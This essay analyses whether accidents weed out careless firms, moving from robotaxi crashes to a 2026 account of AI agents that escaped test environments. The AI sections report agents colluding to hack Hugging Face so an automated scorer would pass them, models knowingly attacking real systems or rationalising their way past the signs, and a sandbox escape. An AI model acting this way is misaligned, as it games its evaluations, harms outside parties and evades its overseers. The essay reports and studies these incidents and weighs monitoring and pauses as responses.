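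Cruise's position then got worse in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | The federal road safety regulator opens an investigation |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars in California |
| By 27 October 2023 | Cruise halts driverless operations everywhere else |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 driving systems to correct the software |
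| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it will cut 24% of its workforce |
| January 2024 | News emerges of a Justice Department investigation |
| 10 December 2024 | GM says it will stop funding Cruise's robotaxis |

The California DMV gave two main grounds for the suspension in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It had determined that the cars were not safe for the public, and it said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no time limit, but Cruise could still test cars with a human ready to take over.

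Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had meant to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting early news reports that wrongly blamed the company for the first collision, at a time when it wanted to expand in San Francisco. This explanation is more favourable to Cruise than the DMV's, and it comes from Cruise's own lawyers. Liedtke (2024) reported the Justice Department's investigation a day after Cruise released the law firm's findings.

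### Why GM gave up

When GM withdrew its funding, it cited the time and money needed to expand the service and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Its announcement (GM, 2024) didn't mention the accident.

GM might have left the robotaxi business even without the accident. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016, and Cruise cost it another $1.3 billion in 2024 while earning little revenue. Ford and Volkswagen had also invested billions in driverless ride services and abandoned them. A consultant whom Mathews interviewed thought Cruise could have built a large fleet but was a long way from making a profit.

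The 2023 accident probably made it easier for GM to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) reports that Cruise had offered rides in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix at its height. Cruise then went more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars, still spending heavily, while Waymo expanded. The competition GM cited came mainly from Waymo.

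### Waymo's growth and safety record

In December 2024 Waymo served Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco and was preparing to open in Miami, Austin and Atlanta. By September 2026 it had added eight more cities to those six. In October it opened its services in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

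*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its highest monthly total in the state and 50% more than a year earlier. According to the same article, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California from July to September, counting any contact, however slight. That was 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 in the previous quarter and the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

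This recent record can't show that Waymo was more careful than Cruise in 2023. Cruise's five million miles before its first pedestrian injury can't show this either, because a count of injured pedestrians leaves out most of the collisions in Waymo's figure. A fair comparison would require both companies' crashes from the months before October 2023, counted the same way and on similar streets.

Waymo's success has also been expensive. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than Cruise cost GM in all of 2024, although the division has other businesses too. Having a patient, wealthy owner may have mattered at least as much to a company's survival in this industry as being careful or reckless.

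### Carefulness and willingness to stop

The two accidents also show that taking care to prevent accidents is different from being willing to stop. Uber had been careless before the Tempe crash, but it stopped everywhere the next day, before any government ordered it to. Cruise's leaders refused to ground their cars when their own safety staff raised the idea. In terms of the Price equation, Uber's failure lowered the average willingness to stop among the remaining companies, while Cruise's failure raised it.

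However, Uber's halt is weak evidence of willingness to stop, because one of its cars had just killed someone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests a week later, so the company could hardly have kept testing there. But Uber also halted tests in three other cities without an order, which suggests that it had some choice.

Cruise stopped operating in California under orders, then chose to stop elsewhere. By then it was under federal investigation and about to recall its software, so the second halt was only partly voluntary. The losses from halting cannot be separated from those caused by the accident itself in either case.

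It would be a clearer test to see whether companies that halted without having had an accident fell behind similar rivals that carried on. If they did, that would support the first reading. Toyota and Nvidia are the nearest examples, but in 2018 they were suspending tests and had no robotaxi customers to lose. Monthly ride counts would also help. If Waymo's rides in San Francisco jumped just after Cruise's suspension, Waymo probably took over Cruise's passengers there. It could not have done so in Houston or Austin, where it had no service at the time.

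In 2026 Waymo stopped using California's freeways for more than two months but kept carrying passengers on other roads. Its rides in the state fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September after freeway trips resumed. Hubbard thinks the halt may have caused the dip but doesn't prove that it did. If it did, a company can suspend part of its service without lasting damage, at least when no strong driverless rival is ready to take its passengers.

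### When accidents select for careful companies

Accidents favour careful companies only if they happen often enough to cancel out the advantage of being careless. Suppose an industry has many companies of two kinds. The careful ones grow by 50% a year. The careless ones spend less money and time on safety and grow by 80%, but each has some chance every year of an accident that closes it down. As a group, the careless companies lose share only if that chance is above one in six. Counting closures, they grow by an average of 62% a year if the chance is 10%, and by 35% if it is 25%.

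This illustration assumes that an accident closes only the company responsible. If the public or the government responds by closing every company, careless companies end up no worse off than careful ones, and they will have grown faster until then. A ban on all companies therefore removes much of the reward for avoiding accidents, along with any advantage from continuing to operate after one. Companies that foresee such a ban may try to restrain careless rivals, as American nuclear utilities did, but robotaxi companies had no comparable body for this.

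The robotaxi accidents were small enough for this kind of selection to work. Each had one victim, investigators could tell what had gone wrong, and other companies survived to benefit. In an industry with few competitors, luck also matters, because a careful company may crash years before a careless one does. Uber is the better example of an accident removing a careless company, because the NTSB documented how it had neglected safety. But the NTSB did not show that Uber's rivals had been more careful.

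Regulators punished Cruise partly for what it told them, so other companies may have learned more from its failure about being open with officials than about driving carefully. That could still make the industry safer, since regulators need the facts to act.

### Why the alarm stayed with one company

The Tempe crash caused some alarm about Uber and some about self-driving technology in general, because it was the first fatal accident involving a self-driving car and a pedestrian. In the first few days, nobody outside Uber could be sure that its software was worse than anyone else's. Boston made its request to NuTonomy and Hyundai promised more caution during this period. The NTSB's findings about Uber's practices appeared 20 months later and gave people a reason to blame Uber in particular, although the NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight and called for better control of testing in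 general.

Arizona's government showed little interest in a wider ban. Since 2015 it had let companies test automated cars without applying for permission. In October 2018, less than seven months after suspending Uber's tests, the governor ordered the creation of an institute to help advance the technology.

San Francisco officials tried to use the Cruise accident to limit the whole industry. On the day of the suspension, City Attorney David Chiu repeated the city's call for the state to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion by all driverless car companies, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). But the DMV suspended only Cruise's permits, and Waymo later expanded in the city and across the state.

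The DMV could act against Cruise alone because it issued permits to each company separately, much as aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX and leave Airbus's aircraft flying. Cruise had also traced the dragging to its own software. Unlike chemical companies after Bhopal, Waymo and Cruise were easy for the public to tell apart.

Cruise's silence about the dragging may have further confined the alarm to one company. The accident raised questions for every operator about when a driverless car should move after a collision and how it could know that nobody was underneath. But once the DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting what had happened, much of the dispute was about Cruise's honesty. Waymo could truthfully treat that as Cruise's problem, even if its engineers still had reason to study the crash.

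## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and the training pauses that followed

Robotaxi accidents mostly alarmed only the company whose car had crashed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' computer systems, and this time a rival reacted within two days. Anthropic searched its own records, found similar incidents and paused part of its training. OpenAI also paused some training, then halted more in September after another model got onto the internet without permission. In November, Anthropic revealed that it had postponed its next model, although it said no incident had prompted the decision. Neither company made any of these steps conditional on a rival doing the same. But neither stopped altogether, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI announced no pauses.

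### The break-in and the agents' motive

In early July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some left the test environment and attacked at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, according to Axios. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

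Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people called the attack a warning shot. No law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. California and New York require reports only of incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI had kept quiet, its rivals might never have learned the cause.

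The evidence on motive comes mainly from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

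Many of these agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less to them, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and against the rules, but they joined because it would help the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the results.

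OpenAI also wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), that the agents rarely "gave up", even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood described the behaviour as score-seeking and not as part of a longer-term scheme. This is partly reassuring, because the agents do not seem to have had plans beyond the test. But other companies also train their models to earn high scores, so they had reason to fear the same behaviour. Unlike Airbus, which could point out that its aircraft had no MCAS, OpenAI's rivals could not claim to have avoided reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which both OpenAI and Anthropic later named as a source of the problem.

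The investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not pay for the work but could remove confidential information from the report.

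Cotra later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening there for a while. The day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model after it escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software. The Hugging Face attack was therefore frightening mainly because it harmed an outside company and became widely known, and less because a model had escaped.

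### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

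Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, they were in fact connected. Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest | Recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
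| A newer research model | Concluded that its target was real and stopped |

Anthropic thought the pattern might mean that more advanced models behave better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents could not establish this.

Anthropic credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the review, the clearest case in 2026 of alarm passing from one AI developer to another. At first, OpenAI's accident led Anthropic only to investigate. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations later on 23 July, after it found transcripts suggesting that Claude, too, might have reached the internet.

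Anthropic also distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's. Its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had broken out through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore regarded its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Yudkowsky and Soares had expected AI companies to find such explanations. Anthropic's had some merit, since its models had received false information about where they were.

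But a bad connection couldn't explain everything, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. By the beginning of September, Anthropic's account of the danger had moved closer to OpenAI's. According to Nolan, Anthropic was describing a pattern of "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5 and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task.

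In early August, Meta also disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted these tools available in case the world needed them, not an immediate slowdown.

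Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing. On the day of publication, SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures, while MLex reported more than 1,200. Fortune also reported more than 1,200 on 29 July. The count had passed 1,290 by about 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August. Nolan's figure of more than 1,100, published in September, was probably an early count.

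Support varied a great deal between companies. thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a tally that Andrew Trask made on the evening of 28 July, using LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Employees of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were conspicuously missing from the signatories. The share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, although on 28 July Anthropic had not yet published its own incidents. This suggests that a company's own accident was not the main thing that alarmed its staff. People who already worried about AI were probably more likely to work at Anthropic, and its leaders' signatures may have made it easier for staff to sign.

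Those leaders included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the cofounders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

Nolan reported that the summer's incidents had prompted the letter. The incidents probably led many people to sign, but the demand was older, since Anthropic had proposed a coordinated pause in June. The signatories also acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic had both already stopped some work by then, without an agreement between them.

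### The pauses of the summer

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

A second worry was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules. It slowed the model's release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) and required stricter safeguards for work on Astra.

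OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons, so it might have slowed some of this work even if no agent had escaped.

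That month Anthropic publicly took a different position. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company saw no need to slow down, arguing that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed.

Around 1 September, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own tests. It had also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of this training had since resumed, but some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

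The August statement did not strictly contradict the pause, because the statement was about capabilities and the pause was a response to incidents. But a rival who read the news in mid-August would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was carrying on as before. Fudenberg and Koh were concerned about firms that race in secret. Anthropic had instead held back without announcing it, and so lost the chance to show OpenAI that it would hold back if OpenAI did too.

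OpenAI disclosed only a little more. In late July, Altman mentioned a pause in training, but the company did not give its scope or its two-week length until three weeks later, and it did not publish the start and end dates.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and some product teams stopped developing new features. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, took on safeguards and security work. Nolan reported that the engineers had started moving in April, so the transfers were not purely a reaction to the break-in.

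### Nine hours on 12 September

Heads of rival companies backed a slower pace in public on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the sequence, in US Eastern time:

| Time | Statement |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes an essay arguing that AI companies must pace development |
| About 11 a.m. | Musk quotes the essay and writes, "Dario is right" |
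| 12.30 p.m. | Altman agrees with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says the essay "points towards the right path forward" |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the break-in as one of two reasons for a change of mind. The other was that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the early summer. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Amodei thought every frontier developer ought to act as if the break-in "had happened to them", rather than treat it as one company's failure.

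This was a direct appeal for shared alarm, but Amodei's request was modest. Pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm this, not halting training. The only step Anthropic committed to regardless of what others did was giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of employees. Companies would limit the speed of progress by coordinating with one another, and Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government help to be legal. A further step would involve authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

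The other three had therefore endorsed a direction without agreeing to a speed. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. He had already favoured a joint pause in January. Musk's support was more surprising because he had stayed out of the July letter.

All four leaders were under outside pressure, so their quick replies may not have been only a matter of alarm spreading from one to the next. The midterm elections were 51 days away. Some lawmakers were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

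Altman announced in an interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The interview appeared that Saturday, but he had given it the day before, so at least this commitment cannot have been a reply to the essay.

### OpenAI halts again and Anthropic postpones its next model

Eight days after these statements, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had circumvented security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the halt ran from 20 September to 1 October and also covered evaluation of those models. It was broader than the summer stop but lasted only 11 days.

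On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

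The main halts of 2026 compare as follows:

| Company and period | What stopped | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations; existing products | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and riskier reinforcement learning | Other training; existing products | Several weeks; longer for some environments |
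| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Existing products | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research and development; existing products | At least six weeks |

None of the companies' announcements made a halt depend on what a rival did, so they went further than the letter, whose signatories had said that no laboratory could slow down alone. But the halts were brief and partial, and customers could keep using the models already on sale. Rojas (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the November delay left Anthropic's current models available. Other work at Anthropic also continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

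Six weeks is still a substantial delay for the industry. Amodei noted that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up nearly half that lead.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic will lose six weeks. The delay is to pretraining, an early stage, so the company might make up time later, although some headlines described it as a delay to the model's release. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the following weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. Rojas put the number at more than 100 technical employees, from teams that included pretraining and reinforcement learning. Moving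 them takes people away from capabilities work even if the postponement turns out to have been convenient.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. This is a small restraint on AI's contribution to building its successors, which was Amodei's other reason for concern in September.

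Despite these measures, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The events of 2026 had evidently made the company willing to slow down but had not brought it close to that belief.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

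Google's clearest public response came from Hassabis, who supported Amodei's essay but did not announce that Google would pause any training. Google employees had also signed the letter, though at a lower rate than employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed the letter on 28 July, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted wide access to "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In August, Meta reported an intrusion by its own model. It attributed the model's internet access to an outside testing company, much as Anthropic had pointed to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but it did not announce a pause in training.

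SpaceXAI's response was mainly Musk's endorsement of the essay, which committed the company to nothing specific. Some of these companies may have slowed work without saying so, just as Anthropic's summer pause went unannounced for weeks.

### Did the alarm pass from one company to the next?

News of the danger clearly spread between companies. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have reviewed its old tests, and its incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer. But each company's decisions to stop most closely followed what it learned about its own models. OpenAI halted work after the July break-in and again after another model reached the internet in September, and Anthropic stopped its cyber tests after it found suspicious transcripts of its own.

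Judging by Meta, having its own incident was not enough to make a company pause either. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did pause, had both endorsed the letter and warned about fast progress, so they may have needed less evidence to pause. With so few companies, it is impossible to separate the effect of their incidents from that of the views they already held.

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. Roon, a commentator on X whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The timing suggests the letter played a smaller role, since OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the break-in and Anthropic stopped its tests five days before the letter appeared. The letter could still have helped make the later restrictions longer or broader.

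Employees also had influence because they could leave for a rival. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei described a similar pressure in the November essay. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to become interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, but the pressure it describes works against the selection argument, because a company that gains talented staff by being cautious recovers some of what it loses by slowing down.

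Lawmakers probably influenced the September statements more than the first pauses. They were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already imposed their first restrictions in July.

The November delay is the hardest to explain. If Amodei is right that no incident caused it, Anthropic slowed down without a new shock, as Roon had hoped companies would do next time. But the September essay had cited the break-in as a reason to slow down in general, so the break-in may have contributed indirectly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as a demonstration of principles that it wanted Congress to turn into law. OpenAI's halts may also have made the delay easier, because a company gives up less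 of its lead when its closest rival has just lost time too.

### Pauses on each company's own terms

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step, but he told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI and Anthropic had each chosen what to stop and when to resume, and other companies learned the details late.

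In Fudenberg and Koh's models, joint restraint depends on trust. Unpredictable pauses do little to build that trust. OpenAI's two-week pause showed that the company would stop some work after a serious accident of its own, but it gave Anthropic no way to know whether OpenAI would stop after an accident elsewhere, or for how long. Each company therefore still had to plan for the possibility that the other would carry on.

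Anthropic's embedded evaluators address part of this problem because they can confirm that a pause is real. The company had begun working with them by the end of November, and a White House accord in September had encouraged similar steps at other companies. But someone still has to decide in advance what should start and end a pause.

Adler also complained that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents, and said they should use the extra time to build them. OpenAI's new monitoring in August aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff would then pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem. This could shorten an attack like the one in July, which had gone on for days, but an agent might do a lot of harm in half an hour. About a month after OpenAI described these measures, another of its models reached the internet.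 The company first reported after the September halt that its frontier training ran with no live internet access.

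## Who did not slow down in 2026, and what the pauses cost

While OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, Chinese developers kept releasing models. Dozens of companies campaigned for open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI announced no pause. By early December none of them had clearly overtaken the two companies that paused. But the pauses were short and left existing products on sale, so they tested the selection argument only weakly.

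### How Beijing replied

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" of the technology, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

Amodei's essay had given Beijing a second reason to object. In it, he urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. He also wanted to stop Chinese developers from smuggling in chips or using foreign data centres remotely. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay too, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*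 (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders were also about to meet in Washington. Beijing was answering a proposal to restrict China as well as a warning about AI, so its answer is poor evidence of how dangerous Chinese officials think the technology is.

*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, argued that the American companies' motive was to keep their dominance of the market. Its evidence was that they were still expanding their computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. The last point was out of date for OpenAI, because Altman had just put off its share sale.

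Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes AI chips, said that people in China probably felt the risks of AI much less than Americans in the industry did. He thought Chinese developers should catch up first, because only then could they perceive the dangers of the most advanced AI. Once they did, he said, they would naturally judge the matter as the leading American companies do. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported these remarks in *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026).

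Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said, "Development is paramount." He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back progress, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers kept releasing models. DeepSeek released a faster version of its V4.1 Flash model in mid-October, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later. According to 字母榜's *Kimi认错，杨植麟还是得学梁文锋* (2026), K3.1 Pro outperformed every OpenAI model then available and came just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Within 48 hours of the launch, Moonshot apologised for using up subscribers' monthly allowances too quickly.

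### Was nobody in China alarmed?

Berkowitz wrote for Axios on 13 September that "no one in China is having the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment." The public record mostly supports this. Guo, Xu and Gao all saw no reason to slow down, and Gao spoke more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

Chinese leaders may fear AI despite the remark. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security published an essay that listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing also saw dangers to economic and social stability. A government with these fears might tighten control over who uses AI and for what, while still wanting its companies to build better models. In July Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to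 China's best open models, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026).

People in China may have seen the break-in differently. The agents were American, and Hugging Face said it could detect them only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused. A Chinese developer could reasonably take this as proof that its products were useful for defence. Nine days before OpenAI's disclosure, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had argued that security comes from openness, and the incident gave people who agreed with him no obvious reason to change their minds.

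Xu's statement is the hardest to reconcile with a shared alarm. If developers take the danger seriously only after they reach the frontier, an accident there will alarm the leaders first, and their pursuers won't be willing to stop until about the time they catch up. Xu's prediction has not had a fair test, since K3.1 Pro came close to the frontier only in late October. Xu also has a commercial interest in the question, because Huawei sells more chips if Chinese developers hurry.

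### How much time a lead buys

Amodei accepted that democracies could not slow down indefinitely while China carried on. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that pacing among American companies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

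The size of the lead therefore matters, but estimates of it differ widely. The research group Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. More optimistic accounts of China's position include China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which reports a Mozilla study.

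| Source | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models from any country since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Four months for Chinese open-weight models |
| China Daily, October 2026 | About 3% in performance, the lowest on record |
| ModelCompare, quoted by 字母榜, October 2026 | 31 days, down from three or four months |
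| Ahmed, November 2026 | May grow to as much as nine months |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. ModelCompare made its estimate when K3.1 Pro had just come out. A gap looks smallest just after the follower launches a model and grows again when the leader launches its next one, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in November. Scores also don't reflect how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model uses. K3.1 Pro produced about 150 million to complete one set of tests, according to 字母榜, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol needed about 67 million. All of these figures compare public models, but American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

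Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is longer than ModelCompare's 31 days but only about a fifth of Epoch AI's seven months. By one estimate Anthropic has given away the whole American lead, and by the other it can afford several more such delays. (Neither is quite right, because other American companies kept training in the meantime.)

In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that today's gap between American and Chinese models matters less than what it would become if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own researchers, chips and data. The rest comes from the United States, through routes such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to fix.

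A simple calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose Chinese developers now advance as fast as American ones, and that 30% of their progress depends on American sources that the United States could cut off. The 30% is an invented figure. The lead would then last for:

| Lead at the start | US at half speed, sources open | US at half speed, sources cut off | US halted, sources open | US halted, sources cut off |
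|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 1 month | 1.4 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 20 months | 4 months | 5.7 months |
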